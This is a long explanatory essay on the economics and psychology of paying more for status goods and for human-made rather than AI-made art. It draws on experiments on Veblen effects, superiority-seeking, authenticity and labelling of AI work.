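Sales figures alone cannot show whether demand slopes upwards. Brands often raise their prices when they are already in fashion and would have sold more anyway. Buyers may also take a high price as a sign that the work is good or that few others will own it. An experiment has to separate these effects from the effect of status.

Heffetz and Shayo varied the displayed price of a good without changing what people had to give up for it. In the laboratory part of *How Large Are Non-Budget-Constraint Effects of Prices on Demand?* (2009), people in Israel chose between combinations of two unfamiliar American sweets. A sticker priced the peanut sweets at either 5 or 20 cents each, while the caramels were always marked 10 cents. To get peanut sweets, participants had to give up caramels, and the number they had to give up differed from one choice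 to the next. Each person made three choices before tasting the sweets and three afterwards, and a die roll determined which of the six chosen combinations they took home.

The higher sticker price raised what people said they would pay, but it barely changed what they chose. A 10% higher sticker price was associated with only a 1 to 2% increase in the quantity chosen, which was often too small to distinguish from chance. A 10% rise in the real cost cut the quantity by about 10%. If both had risen 10% together, as they do in a shop, demand would have fallen by 8 or 9%.

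Heffetz and Shayo then ran a test at a fairly luxurious restaurant in Tel Aviv, where diners could choose any main course from a set menu for the same fixed price. The researchers printed each dish's separate price beside it and, over 14 weeks, changed the printed prices of two dishes by almost 20% at a time. The changes had no detectable effect on what diners ordered.

These results concern price mainly as a sign of quality. Heffetz and Shayo say that they did not examine conspicuous consumption, and participants in the laboratory could not see one another's choices. A test of status has to include purchases that other people can see. *Status and the Demand for Visible Goods* (Clingingsmith and Sheremeta, 2015) reports an experiment that varied whether purchases were visible to others.

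A portrait studio could combine the two designs by randomly offering customers a list price of $900 or $1,800 and printing that price on a card beside the finished picture. Some customers with the $1,800 list price would get a private voucher for $900. The studio would show some portraits at a party for the customers' friends and deliver the others in private. Every customer would see the same samples and learn that a lottery had set the price, so nobody could take the price as a sign of skill. The studio would also announce how many portraits it would make and keep that number the same at both prices. The three buyers would respond differently.

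| Change | Ruth | Omar | Celia |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price doubles, customer pays it, friends see the card | Buys less | Buys less | Buys more |
| List price doubles, voucher covers the increase, friends see the card | No change | No change | Buys more |
| List price doubles, customer pays it, nobody sees the card | Buys less | Buys less | Buys less |
| Price stays the same, studio makes twice as many portraits | No change | Buys less | Little change |

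A Veblen effect would mean that total portrait sales rose when customers paid the doubled price in front of their friends, but not when nobody could see the card. More sales to voucher holders would show only that people like to look as if they have spent a lot. Omar might want a rare portrait even if nobody saw it, so the studio has to fix the number it makes. It should also run the test with AI portraits, to see whether the effect depends on a person having made the picture.

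### How often anyone has measured it

There is good evidence that people pay for status. *Status Goods*, by Bursztyn, Ferman and colleagues, reports an experiment with an Indonesian bank that offered high-income customers either a platinum credit card or a plain-looking card with identical benefits. More customers wanted the platinum card, and they were more likely to use it in social settings. The benefits were the same, so the extra demand must have come from the card itself and what it suggested about its holder. But the experiment varied the type of card, not its price, so it cannot show whether a higher fee would have attracted more customers.

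Direct evidence that a higher price increases sales is much rarer, even for ordinary luxury goods. Fassnacht and Dahm (2018), in *The Veblen effect and (in)conspicuous consumption*, reviewed the research and concluded that researchers had largely neglected the question. They later ran eight experiments, reported in *Growing luxury brands by increasing the price* (2021), and concluded that the effect exists. The motives behind it differed between hard luxury goods, such as watches and jewellery, and soft ones, such as fashion. These results make it hard to deny Veblen effects altogether, but they cover only a few product categories, which is a narrow basis for claims about luxury in general, let alone human-made goods.

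Car makers' response to a US luxury tax provides an indirect test of Bagwell and Bernheim's model. The model predicts that such a tax will not change the price customers pay, because firms already charge what status-seekers want to pay and will absorb the tax out of their profits. A 1990 US law put a 10% tax on the part of a car's price above $30,000. Rolls-Royce, Jaguar and BMW then advertised that they would refund the tax, and Jaguar excluded its cheapest model. Bagwell and Bernheim call this evidence anecdotal, and a firm with too many unsold cars might have made the same offer.

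Economists have had little reason to look for goods that people buy more of when the price rises. Frank Ackerman (1997), in *Foundations of Economic Theories of Consumption*, wrote that Leibenstein's models were more often shown to students as "classroom curiosities" than used in serious research. The law of demand holds that people buy less of a good when its price rises. George Stigler argued that any economist would be glad to discover an exception, so the lack of a proven one shows how rare exceptions must be. But Econlib's account of this argument adds that if somebody reported an exception, other economists would assume that something other than price had caused it. Their suspicion is reasonable when the evidence is a fashionable brand's sales figures, and it is a good reason to randomise the price.

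## Why do people pay more for what others cannot have?

Unlike Celia, Omar does not need guests to see his portrait or know what it cost. A theory about proving one's wealth to onlookers does not explain why he enjoys being the only owner he knows. Alex Imas and Kristóf Madarász, an economist at the London School of Economics, offer a possible explanation in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (2023). They argue that people value a thing more because others want it and cannot have it, a motive they call superiority-seeking.

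Superiority-seeking is easier to test than Veblen's theory, because an experimenter can bar randomly chosen people from buying something and see whether the rest offer more for it.

### The formula

In the basic model, a thing that another person wants but cannot get is worth this much to its buyer:

value = v_i + α × (v_j − v_i)

Here v_i is what the thing is worth to the buyer for its own sake, and v_j is what it would be worth to the other person. The number α (alpha), between 0 and 1, measures how much the buyer enjoys the other person's unmet desire. The second part is zero unless the other person wants the thing more than the buyer does.

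Suppose a print is worth $10 to Omar for its own sake and α is 0.5. His colleague Nadia would also like one.

| What a print is worth to Nadia | Can Nadia get one? | What a print is worth to Omar |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | Yes | $10 |
| $30 | No | $20 |
| $50 | No | $30 |
| $8 | No | $10 |

If Nadia values the print at $30 and the shop turns her away, Omar gains half of the $20 difference between their valuations. He gains nothing if she wants it less than he does. When several people go without, the basic model counts only the person who wants the item most. Imas and Madarász also work out versions that count everyone's unmet desire, and their main predictions still hold.

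This motive differs from an ordinary snob effect, which depends on how many people own the good. A child's drawing is unique, but it doesn't make its owner feel superior if nobody else wants it. Imas and Madarász give the example of someone who has two Swiss watches and is willing to sell one at a fixed price. The seller would prefer a buyer who already has a watch, because selling to somebody without one would satisfy a desire that the seller enjoys leaving unmet. Omar may feel the same about portraits, because when ten of his friends order one, there are ten fewer people who might envy him.

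The same reasoning makes owners reluctant to sell. If Omar owns the only print, ordinary theory predicts that he will sell it to Nadia for anything between $10 and $30. In the model he wants at least $20, because selling also ends the pleasure he gets from owning something she wants and lacks. As α approaches 1, his lowest price approaches $30, and almost no price suits them both. Imas and Madarász suggest this as one reason for the endowment effect, the common finding that people ask more to give something up than others will pay for it.

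### Real and fake diamonds

Imas and Madarász use the example of a diamond ring to show that people can have this motive without an audience. Onlookers can hardly tell a diamond from cubic zirconia, a cheap imitation, so someone who only wants to look rich should buy the fake and spend the savings on something else. But many people want a real diamond and cannot afford one, while almost nobody wants a fake. A superiority-seeker, someone who values having what others want but lack, therefore enjoys the real ring more, even if no one else ever looks at it.

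Preferring a real diamond to a fake does not prove that people value exclusivity, because they have other private reasons to avoid a fake. They may think it shows less commitment, or worry that a jeweller will expose it. The popularity of laboratory-grown diamonds, which far more people can afford, also suggests that the appeal of exclusivity has limits. The couples who chose them did not value owning something out of others' reach enough to pay several thousand dollars more for it.

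### Shutting people out by price or by lottery

A high price can create this kind of exclusion by itself. Suppose ten people are thinking of ordering a portrait and α is 0.5. Two poorer people value a portrait at $1,500 but cannot spend more than $500. Of the eight richer people, two also value it at $1,500 and six value it at $400.

At a fee of $500, the painter sells four portraits, to the two poorer people and the two keen richer ones. Everybody who badly wants a portrait gets one, so the other six have no reason to value it above $400. If the painter raises the fee to $600, the two poorer people can no longer afford one. Their unmet desire raises the portrait's value to the six from $400 to $400 + 0.5 × $1,100 = $950. All eight richer people now buy, so sales double despite the higher fee.

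This is a Veblen effect without any display of wealth, but it depends on the mix of customers. If six of the ten were poorer, two were rich and keen, and two were rich and lukewarm, the same fee increase would cut sales from eight to four. For sales to rise, the higher price has to exclude a few people who badly want the portrait and attract many who were nearly indifferent. This is consistent with Corneo and Jeanne's proof that demand among snobs slopes downwards, because their snobs care about what ownership reveals about income, while these buyers care about who cannot have the portrait.

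Some evidence fits both theories. Bursztyn and colleagues found that when a bank lowered the income needed for one credit card, people who already had the card became more interested in a more expensive and exclusive one. The usual reading is that the first card had become weaker evidence of wealth. Imas and Madarász point out that the holders may instead have enjoyed the card less once more of the people who wanted it could get it.

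A seller can also exclude people by refusing to sell to them instead of pricing them out. Suppose three customers value a print at $10, $10 and $30, and the seller knows this. Charging each customer their own value brings in $50. If α is 0.8, the seller earns more by refusing the $30 customer and charging the other two $10 + 0.8 × $20 = $26 each, which brings in $52. If α is 0.5, those two will pay only $20 each, and the seller should serve all three. Real sellers seldom know what each customer would pay, but Imas and Madarász prove that a seller with enough potential customers can still gain by turning some away at random. They offer this as a reason why nightclubs turn people away even when there is room inside, and why the phone maker OnePlus chose at random who could buy its first model.

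The gain disappears if the people turned away can buy an equally good substitute elsewhere at the same price. Under the model, a portrait painter with a style of her own and a long waiting list has a reason to keep the list long, but painters in general have much less reason to turn customers away, because those customers can go to another painter. Cheap AI portraits may weaken the effect further. If the people who cannot afford a painter are nearly as happy with a $30 print, they have little unmet desire for Omar to enjoy.

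### T-shirts and auctions

Imas and Madarász tested the model in four experiments. In the first, they recruited 118 people through a university and paid each $15 for an unrelated task. They then offered participants a T-shirt made specially for the laboratory, so nobody could look up its price or easily buy one elsewhere.

Participants sat in groups of four, six or eight and wrote down the most they would pay for a shirt. The experimenter then drew a price between $1 and $15, and anyone who had written a higher figure bought a shirt at that price. Since their figure did not affect the price, people had no reason to write anything but their true limit. In some sessions the experimenter first rolled a die in front of everybody and barred one, two or three people from buying, depending on the size of the group.

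The median limit was $2.50 when everyone could buy and $5 when the die had barred some of the group. The average offer was $1.69 higher with some people barred, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about three times in a hundred. Imas later wrote that willingness to pay "roughly doubled", which matches the medians, but the original paper reports an increase of nearly 50% in this experiment. It also estimates α at about 0.9, which would make the $10 print worth $28 to Omar if Nadia could not have one. Imas and Madarász advise against relying on that estimate of α because it assumes that participants guessed correctly how much the others wanted the shirt.

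In the second experiment, 274 people bid in sealed auctions for a single T-shirt, and the highest bidder paid what they had bid. Ordinary theory predicts that barring some bidders will lower the bids, because the rest have fewer rivals. Superiority-seeking pushes bids up. When everyone can bid, the winner is normally the person who wants the shirt most, so they can't enjoy having something that someone else wants more. When the roll of a die bars some people, one of them may want the shirt more than the winner does.

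Random exclusion raised the average bid by 78 cents, a large increase given that the average bid across the whole experiment was $1.41. Imas and Madarász used the bids to simulate a seller's expected earnings.

| People in the group | People barred at random | Expected revenue if all can bid | Expected revenue after exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | $1.70 | $4.04 |
| 6 | 2 | $3.03 | $4.14 |
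| 8 | 3 | $3.84 | $4.68 |

*Simulations by Imas and Madarász.*

In a third version of the auction, participants first rated how much they wanted the shirt, and the experimenter barred those with the lowest ratings. The remaining bidders knew that the people barred wanted the shirt less than they did. Expected revenue stayed close to that of an open auction, as the model predicts. The comparison between this version and random exclusion is the most informative part of the experiment, because the same number of people were barred in both. Bids were higher after random exclusion in groups of every size, but the difference was statistically clear only in groups of six.

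### Anonymous bids for an art print

In both T-shirt experiments, people watched others in the room lose their chance at a shirt. This may have made them feel lucky or think the shirts were scarce. To rule out these explanations, Imas and Madarász ran two more experiments online, where participants never met. They offered a print of a painting by one of the two economists, delivered through an online shop set up for the purpose.

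The larger experiment had 446 buyers, each with $10 to spend and each matched with three strangers. The buyers stated the most they would pay for the print in three scenarios, in which the computer would toss a coin for one, two or all three of the strangers and bar anyone whose coin came up heads from buying it. One buyer in ten had a decision carried out. The researchers told some buyers that the strangers wanted the print at least as much as they did, told others that the strangers wanted it no more than they did, and told the rest nothing about the strangers' interest.

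Buyers who believed that the strangers wanted the print at least as much as they did offered $3.67 on average when one stranger might lose the chance, $3.99 when two might, and $4.35 when all three might, an increase of about 19% from the first scenario to the last. Buyers who believed that the strangers wanted it no more than they did hardly changed their offers. Scarcity and luck were the same for both groups, so they don't easily explain the difference. Display is also an unlikely explanation, since friends who might see the print at home would know nothing about the three strangers and their coins.

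People differed widely, however. When the strangers wanted the print at least as much, 51% of buyers offered more as the risk of exclusion grew, 29% did not change their offer, and 20% offered less. Some of those who offered less may have disliked profiting from other people's bad luck. Imas, who works at the University of Chicago's business school, Chicago Booth, told the school that the motive for offering more "isn't intentional meanness" but something more subconscious. The experiments measured what people offered, so they cannot establish whether buyers were aware of their motives.

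In the other online experiment, 100 people stated the most they would pay for a print in two scenarios. In one, everybody could buy a print, and in the other, only 60 people picked at random by the computer could. A coin toss decided which scenario took effect, and every decision counted. The median limit was $4 when everybody could buy and $6 when 40 people would miss out. Participants answered the two questions one after the other, so some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The previous experiment guarded against this, because buyers who believed that the strangers wanted the print no more than they did also compared several scenarios and did not raise their offers. This experiment had no such comparison.

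Imas and Madarász calculate that a seller would earn more by turning away 40 of these 100 people than by serving them all, as long as each print cost at least $2 to supply. An image file costs almost nothing to copy, so on these figures a seller of digital pictures would probably earn more by selling to anyone who wanted one.

### Human-made and AI-made prints

Unlike those four experiments, *Art and the Machine* (Graelin Mandel and Imas, 2026) compared human work with AI work. People bid for physical art prints, and the descriptions varied how much AI had contributed to each print and whether it was the only copy or one of many. The bidding rules gave people a reason to bid what a print was worth to them. Imas reports that being the only copy added 44% to the value of human-made work and 21% to the value of AI-made work.

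These percentages allow a rough estimate of how much exclusivity adds to the premium for human-made work. Suppose a human-made print sells for $10 and an AI-made one for $6 when each is one of many copies. If each were the only copy, they would sell for $14.40 and $7.26, and the premium would grow from $4 to $7.14. Whatever the starting prices, the human-made print becomes about 19% more expensive relative to the AI-made one, because 1.44 ÷ 1.21 is 1.19. Exclusivity adds $3.14 to the premium in this example, but the original $4 exists even when copies are plentiful, so it needs another explanation.

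Imas attributes the gap to people seeing AI work as reproducible however few copies the seller promises. A human-made print is as easy to copy as an AI one, so if this explanation is right, people must be thinking about the image behind the print. They may think that anybody could type a similar request and get a similar picture, whereas a painter would have to paint again. Owning the only copy of an AI picture would then do little to stop others from having something similar.

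The formula allows a different explanation, because exclusivity is worth less when the people who go without do not want the thing very much. The percentage gain from exclusivity is lower for AI prints only if they lack enthusiasts, the few people who would pay several times what an ordinary buyer would. That seems plausible, since collectors often follow a particular artist, which they can't do with an image generator. A general dislike of AI art would not lower the percentage, because if everybody valued AI prints half as much, the gain from exclusivity would also halve.

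A third possibility is that buyers want art that seems to reveal its creator's mind. Dillion, Hester and colleagues (2026), in *The Psychology of Artistic Authenticity*, found across six studies that people see such art as more authentic, and that replicas can sometimes feel authentic too. AI art may then disappoint buyers, even if nobody can reproduce it, because it seems to have no mind behind it. Selling AI prints with proof that the picture could never be generated again could help separate these explanations. If Imas is right, being the only copy should raise the price of an AI print nearly as much as that of a human-made one.

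According to McGurk and Khachaturov, Mandel and Imas also found that even minimal AI involvement lowered bids far more than its share of the work would suggest. McGurk and Khachaturov compare this to contamination, the feeling that brief contact with something unpleasant spoils an object. On that view, a painter who used AI only to plan a background could lose much of the premium that an entirely human portrait would earn. Buyers might also suspect that a painter who admits to using a little AI really used more. Either way, painters have a strong incentive not to mention minor uses of AI, which makes it harder for buyers to trust those who say they used none.

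### Larger purchases

Participants in the T-shirt and print experiments spent no more than $15 each, using money the researchers had just given them. Someone who adds two dollars to a bid for a souvenir because others cannot have it may still be unwilling to pay an extra $400 for a portrait for that reason. It is also unclear how long the pleasure lasts. Buyers made their offers minutes after hearing about the people who might miss out, and an owner who hangs a picture on the wall for ten years may stop thinking about them.

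The experimenters also excluded people by lottery and said so. Painters and musicians mostly exclude people through their prices and limited time, and buyers rarely learn who went without or how much they minded, so they have to imagine it. Sellers can help by publicising waiting lists and sold-out shows, but this doesn't help a freelance illustrator who has neither.

All participants in an experiment received the same amount to spend, so the results cannot show whether richer people pay more for exclusivity. Imas's forecast that demand for human work will grow as incomes rise depends on that being true. The AI comparison used only art prints, whose buyers are used to caring about the artist and the number of copies. People who hire a translator or buy background music for a shop seldom think about either, and they may not mind if their competitors can get the same thing.

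## Which reasons for preferring human-made work have nothing to do with status?

Ruth pays $870 more for a painted portrait that no visitor sees, so neither Celia's wish to impress guests nor Omar's pleasure in owning what others lack can explain her choice. Psychologists were testing private reasons like hers long before generative AI, mostly by asking why people pay more for handmade goods and original paintings. Some of these reasons depend on the buyer thinking the human work is better, but others could hold even if the AI picture were better.

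### Effort as a sign of quality

Most people find it hard to say how good a poem or an abstract painting is, so they may judge it by the work that went into it. Justin Kruger and colleagues named this habit the effort heuristic and tested it in 2004. Readers rated a poem more highly when they were told it had taken the poet 18 hours rather than 4. Other participants compared two abstract paintings and tended to prefer whichever one they were told had taken 26 hours rather than 4. In an experiment with a picture of a suit of armour, the claimed hours mattered more when the picture was blurred, as one would expect if people rely on effort when they can't see quality.

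The effect is less dependable than this suggests. According to FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, Ziano and colleagues reproduced the painting result in 2023 but not the poem result, and a revised attempt at the poem had mixed results. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, found that the effect also depends on what people believe about art. Participants took effort as a sign of quality when the researchers had led them to think that good art takes effort, but not when they had been led to think it takes talent.

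People say they want evidence of effort. Sultana, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *Struggle Premium*, surveyed 70 people, mostly students, and 72.9% said they would pay more for human work than for AI work. This is weak evidence about spending, because the survey named no price and nobody paid anything. The survey is more useful on what makes effort visible. Respondents most often chose videos of the work in progress, followed by the time spent and written explanations, while mistakes and corrections mattered less. A record of how somebody made a picture may be more convincing than the flaws that Veblen's buyers looked for.

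The effort heuristic doesn't fit Ruth very well. If the painter's two weeks mattered to her only as a clue to quality, she would stop caring about them once she had looked closely at both versions and found them equally good.

### The artist's hand

George Newman and Paul Bloom's *Art and authenticity* (2012) reports five experiments on why people value an original above an identical duplicate. In one, described in Jarrett's *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork* (2012), 180 people estimated the value of two paintings of the same covered bridge. Half learned that two artists had painted the same scene by coincidence, and they gave the paintings similar values. The other half learned that one artist had copied the other, and they valued the first painting especially highly and the copy especially low. Everyone knew that only one of each painting existed, so scarcity does not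 explain the difference. Newman and Bloom concluded that people value a painting partly as the record of an original creative performance.

In the other experiment, 256 people read about a sculptor making a bronze or a craftsman making furniture, either mostly by hand or with machinery doing much of the work. People valued the sculpture much more when it was made mostly by hand, but this made far less difference for the furniture. Newman and Bloom call this contagion, the belief that an object takes on something of a person through contact. In Chicago Booth's *Why We'll Invest in a Banksy*, Daniel Bartels, who has worked with Newman, gives the example of Nicolas Cage's toothbrush, which people might treat as if it contained some part of the actor.

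Participants in both experiments estimated what an object was worth, not what they would pay for it. Somebody with no interest in originals may still know that collectors pay more for them. The sculptor's touch also had a larger effect when the sculptor had made only one copy, so exclusivity may have added to the effect.

Touch also applies to only some of the work that AI now competes with. Songwriters, translators and illustrators who draw on tablets never handle the file that the customer receives. If buyers pay more for their work, they must have another reason, which could be the originality of the performance.

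### Love, and concern for the maker

Fuchs, Schreier and van Osselaer (2015), in *The Handmade Effect*, proposed that buyers feel a handmade product contains the maker's love. Across four studies, people found products more attractive when told they were handmade rather than machine-made. The belief that handmade products "contain love" explained much of the difference, even after controlling for effort, quality, uniqueness, authenticity and pride. People were more willing to buy the handmade version as a gift for someone they loved, but not for a more distant recipient. Effort and quality can't easily explain this, because an acquaintance would benefit from a well-made gift as much as a spouse.

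The effect doesn't hold for every buyer. Researchers at Queensland University of Technology (QUT, 2025) found that people with a strong drive to keep moving from one task to the next felt more love for a mug with no label than for one labelled handmade. It is also uncertain how far the effect extends to commissioned creative work. A potter may plausibly love making mugs, but few people imagine that a copywriter loves writing routine product descriptions.

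Some buyers care about what happens to the maker. They may want artists to earn a living, or object to companies that trained their models on artists' work without permission. *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, 2019) reports that people preferred to see other workers replaced by humans rather than robots. When they imagined losing their own jobs, they preferred to be replaced by a robot, which they found less threatening to their self-esteem. These preferences are about employers' decisions, though, and a person can disapprove of a firm's decision and still buy its cheaper product.

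Wilcox, Laporte and Ward found that people rated bread more highly when the baker used traditional tools to mill the grain, but not when they learned that the company did so only because its competitors had. Chocolate made by traditional methods lost its advantage when people heard that a multinational company produced it. The methods were the same in each case, so people must have been responding to whether the company seemed to care about preserving a culture. A publisher that started using human illustrators only after its rivals had advertised theirs might gain little from advertising its own.

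Companies can also make buyers feel closer to a maker without describing any skill or hardship. The cosmetics firm Lush, for example, puts the maker's face on its products (Fuchs, Kaiser and Schreier, 2022).

### Contact with another mind

Some people value a work because another person meant something by it. In *Brandon Sanderson vs. AI Art*, the writer Cal Newport calls art a kind of telepathy that passes a state of mind from artist to audience, so he finds the idea of reading a book by a language model absurd. Bertram (2026), in *A note on the threat to art from AI*, was at first comforted by a similar thought. When he looks at Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, he considers the intention and struggle behind it, which an AI picture would lack however pretty it was. But both men write for a living, and most people buying a birthday card or a company logo probably don't want anything so intimate.

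Kreuzbauer, King and Basu (2015) suggest in *The Mind in the Object* that people value art because it seems to let them look into somebody else's mind, and that an object does this when its maker controlled how a personal expression took shape in it. To test this, they asked 196 American adults to value a wine glass on a scale from 1 to 9. Everyone read that skilled glassmakers had blown the glasses by hand. Some then read that every glass came out slightly different, and others that the company had found a way to make them all the same.

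| What participants read about | Glasses differ | Glasses are all the same |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 6.87 | 5.82 |
| Durability | 5.97 | 6.79 |

*Average value on a nine-point scale, from Kreuzbauer and colleagues.*

Participants wanted glasses to vary in shape, where a glassmaker can express something, and to be consistent in how long they lasted. They also thought that glasses with varied shapes were rarer, but rarity no longer predicted how much they valued a glass once the researchers accounted for how much it seemed to express its maker. This last check is weaker than the main comparison, because participants rated the glass for expression after they had already valued it.

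In later experiments, Kreuzbauer and colleagues found that duplicates kept their value as long as people thought the maker's expression had gone into each one. They also imagined a program, much like today's generative AI, that produced new Mondrian designs no expert could tell from the painter's own. They expected people to value these designs less, even though each would be as unique as a real Mondrian.

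This explanation implies more demand for AI-assisted work than contagion does. A person who spends a week directing an image generator until the picture matches what she had in mind has expressed something. She might earn almost as much as a painter from buyers who want contact with a mind, but not from those who want an object made by the artist's hand.

### Favouring people or disliking machines

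A preference for human work could come from favoring people's work or from marking AI work down. Researchers can separate these with a label experiment, which shows people the same or matched work and varies only whether it is described as human-made or AI-made. *Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (Zhang and Gosline, 2023) added a group who saw the work without a label, to see whether each label raised or lowered opinion.

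Ten professional writers at a leading consulting firm and ChatGPT, using GPT-4, wrote short advertisements and campaign messages for the same briefs. Then 1,203 people rated the texts and, imagining themselves as the seller, said how much they would pay, up to $1,000, for the right to use each one. Participants who didn't know who wrote the texts preferred ChatGPT's, which scored 5.29 out of 7 for satisfaction, against 4.93 for the professionals'. The typical offer, converted from the logarithms in the paper, was about $125 for a ChatGPT text and $100 for a professional's.

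Telling people that a professional had written a text raised the typical offer by about 20%, to roughly $120, while telling them that ChatGPT had written it barely changed the offer. Even with the label, the human writers had no price advantage, because readers liked their texts less and the label only made up the difference.

Zhang and Gosline argue that the label did not work simply by reminding people that professionals are good at their jobs. They told one group that the texts came from top professionals, ChatGPT or a combination, without saying which was which, and the professionals' texts were not rated any higher. This doesn't fully rule out the explanation, because the group could not know when they were reading a professional's work. People are unlikely to have preferred the professionals' texts as a way to display status, since those who see an advertisement rarely know who wrote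 it.

### Goods that express identity

The preference for human labour varies with what a product is for. In *Preference for human (vs. robotic) labor is stronger in symbolic consumption contexts*, Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2020) asked 144 students to imagine either getting a tattoo or having one removed, by a person or by a supervised robot, and told them the results would be identical. On a scale from 1 to 6, where 6 meant a strong preference for the person, the average was 5.03 for getting a tattoo and 4.03 for removing one.

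In another study, 322 people imagined being a doctor who wanted a printed poster of a skull, and chose between one designed by a person and one designed by an algorithm. The preference for the human design was about twice as strong when the poster was meant to decorate the office as when it was meant to teach patients anatomy. A machine printed both posters, so touch played no part. Granulo and colleagues thought that dislike of the algorithm caused this result, but their experiment can't show that, because rejecting the algorithm's poster always meant choosing the person's.

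One explanation for the pattern is that people want unique things. In a third study, with 402 people, the purpose of the poster mattered to people who scored high on a need for uniqueness, but not to those who scored low. In a fourth, 201 people preferred human production for the frames of their glasses but were indifferent about the lenses. They wanted frames to be more original and uncommon than lenses, and this explained the preference better than love, quality or importance did.

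Someone can want an uncommon picture without sharing Omar's motive. Omar loses interest when more people own a hand-painted portrait, but a buyer who only wants a picture unlike any other has no reason to mind if a thousand people each own a different hand-painted portrait. If buyers want variety, human makers can sell to many of them without making the work less appealing.

Stefano Puntoni, one of the three researchers, expects the preference for human-made work to last and perhaps to strengthen as machines do more, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *What Jobs Will AI Replace*. Generative AI may most weaken the part of the preference that is based on uniqueness, because participants associated robots with identical products, whereas an image generator can make a different design for each customer.

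### When effort is itself a signal

Jimmy Alfonso Licon, a philosopher, argues in Art Style's *AI and Future Creativity Politics* (2026) that people care about effort partly because of what it signals. Carving a good statue takes intelligence, persistence and coordination, so the statue is evidence that its maker has them, while an AI picture proves very little about the person who asked for it. People who noticed such evidence would have chosen better mates and allies, so humans may have evolved a taste for difficult work. Licon draws on Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson, who point out that people pay many times the price of a cinema ticket for a back-row seat at a play. Film gives the director more control, but live actors get no second take, which makes a good performance more impressive.

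This blurs the line between status and the private motives but doesn't erase it, because the signal is mainly about the maker. Ruth's portrait is evidence of her painter's skill, and it can't raise her own standing while it hangs where nobody sees it. An owner can gain status from a maker's skill by displaying the work, and Licon thinks that appreciating difficult art also shows off intelligence and taste. Celia could talk about brushwork at dinner to show off her own.

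The evolutionary argument is about as hard to test as Veblen's, since under both, buyers may not know their own motives. It is also about where a taste came from, which may have little to do with why people act on it now. People probably evolved a liking for sugar because it provided energy, but they eat dessert because they enjoy it.

Licon also argues that a work's history is part of what the work is, which would explain a preference for human-made work without signalling. On this view, a perfect replica of the *Mona Lisa* is a different object from the original because Leonardo did not paint it. He says people often prefer the ashes of the original to a perfect replica. That preference fits his view, but people may also choose the ashes to look devoted to great art.

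### Tests that separate the motives

A studio could learn why its customers prefer a painter by changing one condition of sale at a time and measuring how much more they pay for human-made pictures. The table assumes that buyers always know which pictures a person made.

| Motive | Friends see the purchase | Painter makes 20 similar pictures by hand, not one | Buyer learns it took 26 hours, not 4 | Buyer may never resell it |
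|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing wealth (Celia) | Rises | Little change | No change unless friends know | May fall |
| Having what others lack (Omar) | No change | Falls | No change | May rise |
| Effort as a sign of quality | No change | No change | Rises | No change |
| Artist's touch and originality | No change | May fall a little | Little change | No change |
| Love put into the work | No change | No change | May rise | No change |
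| Concern for artists | Little change | No change | May rise | No change |
| Contact with another mind | No change | Little change | Little change | No change |

A studio can test whether buyers want exclusivity by selling more pictures and seeing whether the premium falls, but the painter has to make the extra pictures by hand. If a machine printed them, the premium could fall because buyers missed the artist's touch, and the studio would wrongly conclude that they wanted exclusivity. *The Vanity of Small Differences* raises the same difficulty about originals, which are both rare and directly connected to the artist.

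The resale test gives the least clear evidence about status. Celia's guests may judge a picture by what similar ones sell for, and a ban on resale would remove those prices. Omar might like the ban, because nobody who missed out could later buy a picture from another owner. Anyone hoping for a profit would offer less, whatever else they liked about the picture. The test suits landscapes better than portraits of customers' relatives, such as Ruth's mother, which have little resale value to lose because few strangers want them. *Paying Twice for Aesthetic Customization* (2023) reports that uniqueness lowers a product's second-hand price.

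These conditions separate status from the private motives better than they separate the private motives from one another. Buying from a previous owner would isolate concern for artists, because the painter earns nothing from the sale but the picture still has the painter's touch, effort and expression. Comparing gifts for a spouse with gifts for a colleague, as Fuchs and colleagues did, would help identify love. The studio could separate touch from contact with a mind by offering a picture that an artist drew on a tablet and a machine printed, since the artist designed every line but never handled the paper.

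## Do buyers pay more for human-made work when real money is at stake?

Ruth pays $870 more to have a person paint her mother, but most people in the experiments on motives paid nothing. Most respondents to the survey by Sultana and colleagues said they would pay more for human work, but they may have said so because it seemed the decent answer. Economists have since run experiments in which participants give up money or time for what they choose. Any premium in these experiments is usually much smaller than the surveys suggest, and some researchers could not detect one.

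### Estimated prices for paintings

In *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, Horton, White and Iyengar report six experiments on labelling art as human-made or AI-made, run with 2,965 people between 2017 and 2023. In the last one, 527 Americans looked at paintings supposedly for sale at a private gallery, all of which the image generator Midjourney had produced. Some read that Jamie Kendricks, an invented artist, had created the first painting they saw. Others read that an AI program had made it "entirely of its own accord". The AI label lowered the painting's estimated value by 62% and the time people thought it had taken by 77%.

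These values are guesses about prices. In an earlier experiment with the same gallery story, participants learned that most of the gallery's paintings sold for $150. They then said what the gallery should charge and what they would pay themselves, "assuming that you wanted this painting". Someone who would never buy the painting can answer both questions by thinking about what collectors pay, so the 62% may describe people's beliefs about the art market better than what they would spend. The labels also differed in more than whether a human made the painting, since one named an artist who might have a career and a following, while the other mentioned only an anonymous program.

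### Human and AI work side by side

People's opinions of human and AI work differ more when the same person judges both. In the first experiment, Horton and colleagues asked 119 people to rate 28 images each, half randomly labelled as human-made and half as AI-made. More than 70% of participants said they could not have told human from AI images without the labels. On a seven-point scale, the AI-labelled images scored 0.45 points lower for how expensive they seemed and 0.30 lower for skill. They also scored lower, by smaller margins, on qualities that a label cannot change, such as how colourful they were.

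Horton and colleagues removed the comparison in their next experiment, with 415 people. Some participants saw the images without labels, others were told that AI had made all of them, and the rest were told only that AI had made some. Participants still judged the images described as AI-made to be less expensive and less skilful than the unlabelled ones, but the differences in colour and complexity were no longer statistically clear.

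This is probably because people who see both labels can compare them and may mark the AI pictures down for everything, while people who see only one have to judge the picture itself. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar result outside art. Jakesch and colleagues showed people Airbnb profiles written by humans and described some of them as AI-written. This lowered trust only when readers believed they were seeing a mixture of human-written and AI-written profiles.

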